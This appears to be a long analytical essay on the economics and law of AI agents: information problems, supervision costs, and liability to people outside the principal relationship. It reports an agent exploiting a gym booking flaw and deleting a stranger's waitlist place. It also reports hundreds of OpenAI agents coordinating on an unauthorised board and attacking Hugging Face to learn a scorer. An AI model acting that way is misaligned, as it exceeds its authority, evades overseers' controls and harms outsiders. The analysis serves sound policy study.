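Insurance could cover ordinary failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional firms for mistakes in their services, as one possible part of an insurance market for AI agents. A supplier may not know whether its existing policy covers an agent's mistakes, since some policies neither explicitly include nor exclude them. Insurers can also add exclusions for AI losses or raise prices sharply after a bad year.

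To set a fair premium, an insurer has to know more about the agent than the buyer does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes estimating likely losses from records of agents' behaviour, the settings in which they work and the customers' exposure. In the warranty example, the fair premium for W = 200 would be 10 for a good agent and 100 for a bad one. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would face the same lemons problem as the buyer. If it charged everyone 55, good suppliers would lose 25 on each sale at a price of 100.

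### Which protections could work

Disclosure is the least intrusive remedy. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure with 330 people who judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could use their own judgment or choose one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was imperfect because a third of the bad systems also had high accuracy scores.

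People who saw the labels earned significantly more when three or six of the ten systems were bad, but when nine were bad, the gain was small and not statistically significant. This is because a high score is less reliable when more systems are bad. With three bad systems, seven of the eight with a high score are good, but with nine, only one of the four is, so even a careful reader of the labels would do better to decide for herself.

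Another group faced nine bad systems and one good one, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They still gave AI only 57.7% of their decisions, although the good system would have been right more often than most participants. Erlei and colleagues kept the price fixed and had no real sellers, so the experiment couldn't show whether disclosure keeps good suppliers in the market.

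A useful disclosure would give an agent's measured failure rate on a particular kind of job, with the version and the date. *Token Arena* (2026), a public benchmark, sensibly penalises model providers whose outputs differ from the original model's without notice, but not those that openly label a cheaper version. Researchers could test whether disclosure works by giving failure rates to a randomly chosen group of real buyers and checking whether their agents then made fewer mistakes on the buyers' own jobs.

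Certification adds an independent check. If a certifier ran 20 jobs and passed any agent with at most three failures, a good agent from the example would pass 98% of the time and a bad agent about 0.1% of the time. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one would take about 150 jobs. It is harder to ensure that buyers receive the agent the certifier tested, so certifiers should buy the service anonymously, use new tasks and test again after updates.

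A certifier may also favour the suppliers that pay it. Mittal proposes that certifiers publish tests that others can rerun, and post a deposit that they lose if a rerun exposes false results. This works for jobs whose answers can be checked, but less well for legal advice or design. Certification would be worth its cost if certified agents failed less often than uncertified ones at the same price, on customers' ordinary jobs as well as in the tests.

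Insurance makes most sense as backing for a warranty, since the insurer's capital protects customers when a fault affects all of them. But spreading the risk over a hundred suppliers helps little if they all use the same model. An insurer could limit how much it covers per model or require suppliers to keep part of the risk. It would be good evidence for insurance if premiums predicted later failures and insurers paid claims in full after a fault in a widely used model.

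A mandatory warranty costs bad suppliers the most. If the law required every supplier to pay 200 for a failure, a good agent would cost 80 in total to supply and a bad one 110. Good suppliers could then undercut bad ones, which reverses the lemons problem. In Erlei and Meub's one-off markets, a rule that forced experts to solve the buyer's problem brought all the buyers back to the market. But the simulation enforced that rule perfectly. A real customer would have to prove the failure, and the supplier would have to be able to pay.

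The law would also remove cheap agents that some buyers want. A bad agent worth 20 and costing 10 is a reasonable purchase for someone who needs a rough first draft and knows what she is getting. A rule could let suppliers sell such agents without a warranty if they clearly said so, but voluntary warranties already achieve this when suppliers can pay. A mandatory warranty is easier to justify for jobs such as moving money, where buyers can't judge the risk and a failure is expensive. Regulators could introduce the requirement for some kinds of job before others and compare failure rates, prices, and the share of valid claims that suppliers paid.

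## What does it cost to supervise and correct AI agents?

A warranty compensates a buyer for an agent's failures, but not for the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work. To find out whether delegation is worthwhile, she has to add the cost of that time to her losses and the supplier's fee, then compare the total with what a person would have cost.

### A hundred reports

Suppose a manager needs 100 reports, each of which would take a person 60 minutes, or 6,000 minutes in all. She gives the work to an AI agent and spends 5 minutes writing instructions for each report and 10 minutes reviewing it. Twenty reports need 30 minutes of rework each. Two more contain errors that she misses, and each of these takes 20 hours to fix later. The second column shows what happens if she halves her review time and the number of undetected errors doubles.

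| Cost in minutes | 10 minutes' review | 5 minutes' review |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 500 | 500 |
| Review | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rework | 600 | 600 |
| Undetected errors | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Total | 4,500 | 6,400 |

The longer review saves her a quarter of the 6,000 minutes, while the shorter one takes more time overall than giving the work to a person. If she would otherwise have reworked the two extra errors, the total for the shorter review falls slightly, to 6,340 minutes. But if she timed only her own work until she handed the reports over, she would count 2,100 minutes with the longer review and 1,600 with the shorter one, and would conclude that less review was better.

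The table omits the agent's speed because she can do other work while it runs. Even an agent that never made a mistake would take 15 minutes of her time per report as long as she kept checking its work, so it could make the work at most four times faster.

The comparison should also include the agent's fee, although the fee is the price of the service and not an agency cost. If the agent costs $1 per report and the manager's time is worth $60 an hour, the fee for 100 reports adds the equivalent of 100 minutes of the manager's time.

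The human baseline should also include missed errors. If the person also lets one 20-hour error through, the baseline rises from 6,000 minutes to 7,200, and using the agent takes less time even with the shorter review. Instructing and supervising an employee would raise the baseline further.

### How much review is worth paying for

The manager can avoid guessing what an error costs by working out the cost at which her decision would change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, calls this the break-even defect cost:

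break-even cost = minutes saved ÷ extra undetected errors

With the longer review, she saves 3,900 minutes before counting the two undetected errors, so she breaks even if each error takes 1,950 minutes, or 32.5 hours, of her time. With the shorter review, she saves 4,400 minutes but misses four errors, so she breaks even at 1,100 minutes, or about 18 hours, per error. Each error takes 20 hours, so the agent is worth using with the longer review but not with the shorter one.

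Lijo also models how long a sensible person should check. Checking has diminishing returns, and the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The manager finds 20 of 22 faulty reports in 10 minutes each, which makes κ about 4.2 minutes. The model then gives these totals for her hundred reports:

| Review per report | Undetected errors | Total minutes |
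|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 26,900 |
| 5 minutes | 6.6 | 9,400 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 4,500 |
| 17 minutes | 0.4 | 3,300 |
| 30 minutes | 0.02 | 4,200 |

On this model, halving the review more than triples the undetected errors, so the doubling in the first table was a mild assumption. She should review for about 17 minutes, the point at which another minute of checking costs as much as it saves. The formula is

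V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ)

where q is the share of reports that are faulty (0.22), c is the cost of an undetected error (1,200 minutes) and R is the cost of rework (30 minutes).

Under this formula, a better agent saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because she checks it less. If the agent got only 5% of reports wrong, she should cut her review to 11 minutes, and the number of undetected errors would stay at about 0.4 per hundred. The finished work improves only once the agent is wrong less than about 0.36% of the time, when she should stop checking. To be 95% confident that the agent had reached that level, she would need to audit about 840 reports in a row without finding an error.

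Overestimating the agent's reliability also raises her total more than underestimating it does. If she thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it really is, she reviews for under 8 minutes and her total rises from 3,300 to 6,100, slightly more than a person would take. If she thinks it is ten times less reliable than it really is, she checks too much, but the total rises only to 3,900.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment does not show how people would behave. People also grow less attentive after approving many requests, so a real manager might find fewer errors in her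 seventeenth minute than the formula assumes. Lijo shows that the exact numbers depend on the shape of the detection curve, but misplaced trust never makes the work slower or more accurate, whichever shape is used.

### What company records show about review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest detailed study of a single company's review work, covering 802 developers at a business software firm. It uses 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the product) from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests.

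Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The rollout was not random, and in their main estimate the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

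The company had therefore moved towards the shorter review in the first table, but He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged 85% of pull requests into the product, compared with 91% before. Reversals of earlier changes fell slightly as a share of the total. AI reviewers, which checked 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught some of the errors that people no longer looked for. But the reversal rate doesn't include faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in a later change.

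The study measures output and review load well, and it captures part of the fee. Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request, equivalent to around 15 minutes of a developer's time at an assumed $75 an hour. The study does not record how long developers spent writing instructions or reading code. In the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but this is elapsed time, and reviewers may have spent most of it on something else.

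Less detailed studies suggest that thin review is common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend as much on who uses AI as on the AI itself. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

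Comment counts and merge times are poor measures of how long people spend reviewing agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents' requests could have merged faster because their tasks were easier, and the extra comments could reflect more faults or more conscientious reviewers.

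The evidence on errors conflicts. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software vendor, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Incidents are closer to undetected errors than reversals are, so these data give a reason to doubt that the stable reversal rate at the company He and colleagues studied means stable losses. But Faros did not estimate what each incident cost, so a slow-loading page counts the same as a lost database.

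### Code that does not become a product

If human review limits output, a large increase in code should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

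Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, so one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if a stage of production depends equally on code and human review, doubling the code without adding review raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

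The study measures how much extra work gets through the later stages, but not how long people spend on those stages or the cost of the errors in that work. Supervision also doesn't account for the whole gap between 180% and 30%. Agents may save their changes in smaller pieces, and some of the extra code may be experiments that nobody meant to release.

### How often people step in, and how long the work takes

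Agents often need human help during longer tasks, before there is anything to review. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The data come from sessions by OpenAI's own research staff. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figure excludes sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

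This measures how often people correct an agent during a job, not how long the corrections take. If half the jobs need one correction, people spend an average of five minutes per job when each correction takes ten minutes, but an hour per job when each takes two hours. The figure also excludes failed tasks, on which a researcher may have spent an afternoon before giving up. OpenAI's fee data are clearer. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would pay for four hours of a researcher's time at an assumed $150 an hour.

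Randomised trials come closer to measuring total working time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers a total of 246 tasks in projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The recorded times included instructing the AI and correcting its output, but not dealing with faults that surfaced later.

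That result is now dated, because the developers used tools from early 2025. The average also doesn't show how many tasks AI helped with, because each task was done either with AI or without it, never both. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of them.

METR (2026), which ran the trial, has since tried to repeat it with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken.

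Asking people directly would be cheaper, but participants' estimates in the first trial were off by 39 percentage points. In a May survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Such overall estimates also do not separate instructions, review and rework, so they cannot show which of them uses up the time saved. If a survey asked only how long people spent correcting AI output, researchers would still need records of that work to check the answers.

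### Work outside software

The broadest evidence on other jobs comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took an experienced professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

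The researchers then calculated how much time an expert would save by trying a model, reviewing the result and doing the task herself if the result was not good enough. OpenAI had announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Counting review and the redoing of failed work, GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster, according to Lijo. He also calculates that review alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, which implies almost two hours of checking on a seven-hour task.

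GDPval therefore gives figures for review and rework, though for models that are now a year old. It excludes most of the time needed to write instructions, because each task came with its full context. It also does not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and it assumes that the reviewer recognises every unsatisfactory result. In the worked example, that assumption would remove the row for undetected errors, which is more than half the total.

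An experiment with management consultants did record errors. As Lijo describes it, Dell'Acqua and co-authors chose one task that the model was likely to get wrong. Consultants with access to AI finished it faster than those without, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. If the control group had taken 60 minutes and the AI group 50 (invented figures), the break-even loss would have been 10 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 minutes per additional wrong answer. Most clients would lose more than that by acting on bad advice.

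None of these studies estimates the cost of an error that reached a client. Legal awards give a figure for single cases, such as the C$812 Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. But that figure excludes the airline's legal costs and staff time, and nobody has published how many answers the chatbot got right.

### Why the largest losses go uncounted

Suppose one task in 500 ends in a loss of 500 hours. These losses add an average of 60 minutes to every task, which is as long as a person would have needed to do it. A trial with 125 AI-assisted tasks has a 78% chance of containing no such loss, in which case the agent would appear to save much more time than it does. If the trial contained one, the loss would add four hours to the average task, and the agent would appear to waste far more time than it saves.

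A larger sample helps only if the researchers weigh each error by how much harm it did. The records in He et al. are long enough to contain some rare disasters, but in a reversal rate a disaster counts the same as a typing error.

Some errors also surface after the study period ends. He et al. checked whether developers opened bug fixes within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. If faults take six months to surface on average, and each remaining fault is equally likely to surface on any given day, a 14-day check finds about 7% of them. When the rest surface, the person who has to deal with them may work in another team, or may be a customer or outsider whose time the company does not record.

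Less review of agents' work can make a company's records look better in the short run, because errors that reviewers would have found go unlogged.

### A study that would measure the whole cost

An insurer that handles routine claims could run a better test, because every claim has to go to somebody and overpaying one loses a known amount of money. Software would randomly assign each claim, as it arrived, to an employee, an agent with a brief human review, or an agent with a long one. Staff could not swap or decline claims, which would prevent the selection that spoiled METR's second trial. Comparing the two agent groups would show how much loss each extra minute of review prevents.

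Using claims that the insurer would have to settle even without AI also avoids an inflated baseline. Epoch AI points out that some code written with AI would have been too expensive to write without it, so counting all the hours a person would have needed overstates the gain from AI.

The insurer would have to record these costs in all three groups:

- Minutes spent on instructions, review, interventions and rework, including a manager's time supervising the employee.
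- Wages for the employee's work, and the fee for the agent's.
- Errors that independent auditors find in a random sample of settled claims, without being told who or what handled them.
- Losses that surface over the following year through appeals, complaints and recovered overpayments, each traced back to the original claim.

People's time is hard to measure. In a February note, METR (2026) estimated it for seven of its own staff from the messages they typed to a coding agent, which left out their work with other AI tools. The insurer could log which claim was on each person's screen and occasionally ask what they were doing. It could also test the auditors with planted errors.

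If the employee lets a costly error through in 1% of claims and the agent in 2%, the study would need about 2,300 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing rates of rare losses would take far more claims. With 4,000 claims in a group and one large loss in every 500, the researchers would expect eight large losses, and the true rate could easily be half or double what they observed. A fault in the agent's model could also affect many claims at once, so 4,000 claims from a single month would be less informative than the same number spread over several updates to the model.

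The insurer should report minutes, money and errors separately, along with the break-even cost of an error, so that a firm whose errors cost more can redo the comparison. The researchers should also repeat the calculation without the largest loss. If that changes which group is cheapest, one insurer's data are not enough to answer the question, and several insurers would have to pool their claims.

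## Who answers to people harmed outside the relationship?

In agency theory, residual loss counts only harm to the principal, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. For example, an insurer could record every minute its staff spend on an AI agent and every claim the agent overpays, and still miss the harm the agent causes to people who have no dealings with the insurer.

Suppose a place in a full fitness class is worth $20 to a user and $30 to the stranger who booked it. If the user's agent cancels the stranger's booking and takes the place, the user gains $20 and bears no residual loss, but the two people together are $10 worse off. A less capable agent that missed this option would leave the user with a residual loss of $20 and do the stranger no harm. Judged by agency costs, the usual measure, the less capable agent is worse. Lower agency costs can therefore mean more harm when a principal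 gains at someone else's expense.

### A place on the waiting list

A similar incident occurred in Melbourne in April 2026, though the public learned of it only when ABC News reported it on 10 August. Andrew Bird, who works in AI, was using OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model to book gym classes that filled quickly. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), which draws on Bird's blog, the agent found that the gym's software had weak checks on what each user could do and used this to book classes well outside the normal booking window. When Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether he could move up, the agent removed the person in first place.

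Reports differ on what Bird gained. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the agent took the first place for him. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays the BBC's account, quotes the agent telling Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. The second version is more plausible, because removing one person moves everyone behind them up by one. The stranger lost their place so that Bird and two other people could each move up one position.

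Bird told the agent to reverse the removal, but it couldn't and said the stranger would have to rejoin at the back. He then had it report the flaw. IBTimes UK found no indication that anyone told the stranger what had happened.

The agent was not perfectly obedient, because Bird had asked a question and, as Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), points out, had not explicitly approved the removal. But the agent was working only for him. If he had been pleased with the result, an economist adding up his agency costs would have found nothing wrong.

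### An outsider harmed against the principal's wishes

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also harmed an outsider, but OpenAI, their principal, had not wanted them to. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

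The scale of the attack surprised the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find either a few agents that had escaped separately or a group that had started from one agent. *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report from Newsbeast, reports that many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of their test. With few exceptions, they joined it anyway. The counts are probably more reliable than the finding on motive, which the investigators inferred from what the agents wrote.

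In this case, tighter control of the agents would have served the principal, OpenAI, and protected the outsider, Hugging Face, so lower agency costs would have meant less harm. But if a gym member is happy for his agent to jump the queue, tighter control over it would not protect the other people in the queue.

Hugging Face also knows which company ran the agents, and that company can pay. The person removed from the waiting list had neither advantage.

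### Employee or contractor?

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, even when the employer was careful. It usually does not apply to someone who hires an independent contractor. To tell employees from contractors, courts look mainly at who has the right to control how the work is done.

Bird said what he wanted and left the method to the agent, as a client does with a contractor. But he could also have dictated each step, read everything the agent wrote and stopped it at any moment, which is more control than most employers have, so the test gives no clear answer. Treating the agent as a contractor would also be odd, because the rule assumes that the victim can sue the contractor instead. In TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney points out that only a legal person can be liable. An Australian court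 would probably not extend vicarious liability to software, since the High Court refused in 2024 to extend it to relationships that merely resemble employment.

Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* offers courts a way to use these old rules without deciding what kind of worker a program is. Yao would have them read the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. The rules would depend on how the person and the agent were working together at that point:

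- In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- In collaborative planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out or carries out the steps. If the person sets the goal, courts can borrow the contractor test. If the person follows the AI's advice, they can borrow the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation.
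- In autonomous drift, the agent changes its intermediate goals or acts without checking with the user. Courts can then borrow the rules on employees who stray from their work, known as "frolic and detour", along with strict product liability.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to arrange access, but not to commit him to a large payment. Yao allows a single incident to move between categories, so Bird's booking request would count as collaborative planning and the removal as drift.

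The log would be valuable evidence in the gym case because the agent's messages record what it did and why. But whether Bird authorised the removal matters less to the stranger than in a dispute between Bird and his suppliers. Employers have long had to pay for harm done by overzealous employees, such as a nightclub bouncer who handles a customer too roughly, because the bouncer is still doing the employer's work. An employee who goes off on business of his own is on a frolic, but Bird's agent had no business of its own. If the law treated it as his employee, Bird would probably have to answer for the removal even though he never asked for it.

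### Who could have prevented it

In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm. It does not have to decide what the agent is or what it intended, which is why Ayres and Balkin favour this kind of standard. Each of the likely defendants in the gym case could have done something:

| Possible defendant | Precaution that might have prevented the removal |
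|---|---|
| Bird | Telling the agent not to touch other people's bookings |
| OpenClaw's developers | Making the software pause before it changes another person's record |
| Anthropic | Training the model to refuse such changes |
| The gym and its software supplier | Checking that a cancellation comes from the member it affects |

The case against the software supplier looks strongest, because anyone could have exploited the flaw, with or without AI. Before Bird asked about the waiting list, the agent had told him that it had got around the booking window. This weakens his position, because a careful user might then have expected the agent to break another rule.

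Yao doubts that foreseeability helps much when the specific mistake was unpredictable, but cites Anat Lior's reply that courts can ask whether failures of this general kind were foreseeable. After the publicity in August, a developer could hardly claim they weren't. Yao accepts the reply as a reason to find that someone owed a duty of care, but not as a way to divide the blame.

How a court divides the blame can determine whether the victim gets paid in full. Suppose the victim lost $1,000, and a court put 50% of the fault on the software supplier, 30% on the developer and 20% on the user. If the supplier is bankrupt and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim gets $500. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1,000 from the developer, which then has to recover what it can from the others.

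The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. Negligence law mainly compensates people for injury and property damage. Courts rarely make one stranger pay another for disappointment or a purely financial loss, so a missed class would probably not support a claim. If the list had been for hospital scans and the delay had made a patient's illness worse, the same conduct by the agent could lead to a large award.

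Hugging Face would have an easier claim. OpenAI designed the test, and Newsbeast reports that METR found the agents that began communicating had been given an impossible task by mistake. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, some safeguards were also disabled or ineffective.

### Liability without fault

Under product liability, victims usually don't have to prove carelessness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the estate of a boy who had used a companion chatbot sued the chatbot's maker for negligence and a defective product. Thoughtworks reports that the court let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but the case ended in January 2026 without a judgment on liability. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, and a lost place on a waiting list does not easily fit any of these.

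Strict liability for dangerous activities goes further, because whoever carries out the activity pays even if nothing was defective. Courts reserve it for activities like blasting, so it would not cover an agent that books fitness classes.

In 1980, Steven Shavell set out an economic case for extending it. Under negligence, a user who takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so she has no reason to consider it when deciding how often to use the agent. Suppose each use is worth $2 to her and costs other people $3 on average, even with every sensible precaution. She keeps using the agent under negligence but would stop under strict liability, because she would have to pay the $3. But if she alone had to pay, the gym would have less reason to fix its software, which may be the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

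### What legislators have changed

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, a defence similar to the one Air Canada tried to use for its chatbot. According to Yao, the statute applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the system. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If Hugging Face sued under Californian law, the lack of human direction alone would not protect OpenAI.

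AB 316 would do much less for the person removed from the waiting list. Bird and the companies could no longer blame the agent, but they could still argue that they took reasonable care or that the law does not compensate this kind of loss.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a statute can give outsiders a claim against an AI supplier. A job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applications. In July 2024, according to Thoughtworks, the court held that the complaint plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' "agent" under discrimination law when it did hiring work for them. In May 2025, the court preliminarily allowed age-discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. It has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and a dispute over class certification was still pending in late September 2026.

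The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company, not the software. The case matters because discrimination law gives applicants rights of their own, whether or not the software does exactly what the employer wants. The gym member has no comparable right to keep a place in a queue.

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties only to high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their intended use, in fields such as education and justice. A general assistant that books gym classes would probably not qualify. When an agent does qualify, responsibility for it is scattered among companies, which Gardhouse and colleagues call a "many-hands problem". Even a deployer that receives every disclosure it needs may lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent.

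The companies that make an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's categories, even though a tool can be essential to what goes wrong, as the gym's booking software was. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make such companies share information, but a gym's software supplier may have no contract with anyone who built the agent.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a victim would have to use another law or hope that a regulator acted. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025. Even if a regulator fined one of the companies, the fine would not compensate the person who lost the booking.

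### When the victim cannot collect

Liability rules do little if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose a user with $5,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but the most he can lose is $5,000, so his expected liability is $50. He would not spend $500 on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though its expected benefit is 20 times its cost.

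Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one victim to sue. If an agent costs 10,000 people $10 each, the total is $100,000, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $10. A group claim or a regulator can solve this, provided somebody notices that the small losses have the same cause.

The victim also has to know whom to sue. The person at the top of the waiting list would have seen only that their place was gone, and the incident became public because Bird wrote about it. If one victim in 20 could trace a $1,000 loss to the person responsible, that person would pay an average of $50 per victim. Courts could restore the incentive by multiplying the award by 20, but many users could not pay $20,000. The registers that Rajagopalan and others propose would make agents easier to trace, reducing the need for such large awards.

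Criminal law does not fill these gaps. IBTimes UK identifies three Australian computer offences that could cover what the agent did, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. All three require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Bird seems to have learned of the removal only afterwards, and IBTimes UK found no sign of any charges.

### Agents that refuse, and insurance that pays

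Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have to build agents that check their constraints, show how reliable their information is, confirm their plans with the user and keep logs. An agent that met this standard might have asked Bird, "This will remove another member from the list. Continue?" A user who clicked yes could still harm the stranger, but he would then know what he was doing, which would make it much easier to hold him responsible in civil and criminal law.

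A law-following agent would refuse instead of asking. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want this most in high-stakes settings such as government, where agents would have to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Bird's agent had found that the system did not check who was cancelling. If it had applied the computer-crime laws to itself as if it were a person, it would have had good reason to stop.

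Designing an agent that applies the law correctly is harder when the agent has few facts. A parent who cancels a child's booking and a stranger who cancels someone else's may send the gym's server the same request. An agent that refused both requests would be safe but annoying, and users would have a reason to switch to one that carried out both.

A narrower duty to refuse would be easier to apply. For example, a rule could bar agents from changing another person's record without evidence of that person's permission. Researchers could test this by building mock booking sites with the same flaw and counting how often agents exploit it, both when the user asks whether he can move up and when he orders the agent to remove someone. The Hugging Face incident suggests that teaching agents to recognise the limits of their authority is not enough, since many of those agents recognised the limits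 and carried on.

Businesses can also protect outsiders without relying on the agent. ASD advises online services to authenticate their users properly, and a check on whose place was being cancelled would have stopped Bird's agent regardless of how Anthropic had trained it. ASD also advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but booking a gym class sounds very low-risk, and the danger came from what the booking system let the agent do.

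Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims when the defendant cannot pay. Voluntary insurance may help customers identify good agents, but compulsory insurance would protect people who never chose the agent, as motor insurance protects pedestrians. If one agent in 10,000 caused $50,000 of harm each year, the average cost would be $5 per agent a year, plus the insurer's expenses. British motor insurers also fund a body that compensates victims of untraced drivers, and insurers of AI agents could do the same for victims of unidentified agents.

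Somebody would have to check that each agent was insured, but OpenClaw is free to download, so there may be no sale at which to check. Lawmakers could require the company that charges for the underlying model to check, although this would not cover models that people run on their own computers. An insurer also pays only if its customer is legally liable. Unless courts or legislators decide that losing a place in a queue deserves compensation, Bird's insurer would pay nothing to the person his agent removed.

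### What agency law already does for outsiders

Defenders of agency law can reply that an agent has to follow only lawful instructions, and that a principal who orders a wrong is responsible for it, whether she uses an employee, a contractor or a program. Principals are also liable to outsiders for contracts their agents make with apparent authority and for many wrongs they did not order. Agency law therefore already condemns an agent that hacks a rival for its user, even without Kolt's proposal that agents be loyal to a wider set of interests.

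This is a good answer to the charge that agency law ignores outsiders, but part of the protection it describes depends on the agent being human. An assistant who removed a stranger from a waiting list on his employer's orders could be sued or prosecuted, and he might be ashamed to do it, so some assistants would refuse. When a program replaces the assistant, the victim loses both a possible defendant and someone who might have refused. Training the program to refuse can restore the chance of refusal, and insurance can partly make up for the missing defendant.

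The reply does not fix the economic theory, which leaves out the stranger's loss. Economists could add that loss to the total. In the fitness class example, the agent that takes the place would then cost $30, all borne by the stranger, and the less capable agent would cost $20, all borne by the user. The ranking would reverse in favor of the less capable agent. But a user choosing between them will still prefer the more capable one unless someone makes her pay the $30.

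Agency law also does little to help outsiders when an agent harms them lawfully. Suppose an agent books a place in every popular class at a gym the instant booking opens, then cancels the ones its user doesn't need before the gym's deadline. It has followed the law and the gym's rules, yet members who book by hand can no longer get in. Nobody owes them damages, so they have to persuade the gym to limit how many places each member can hold.
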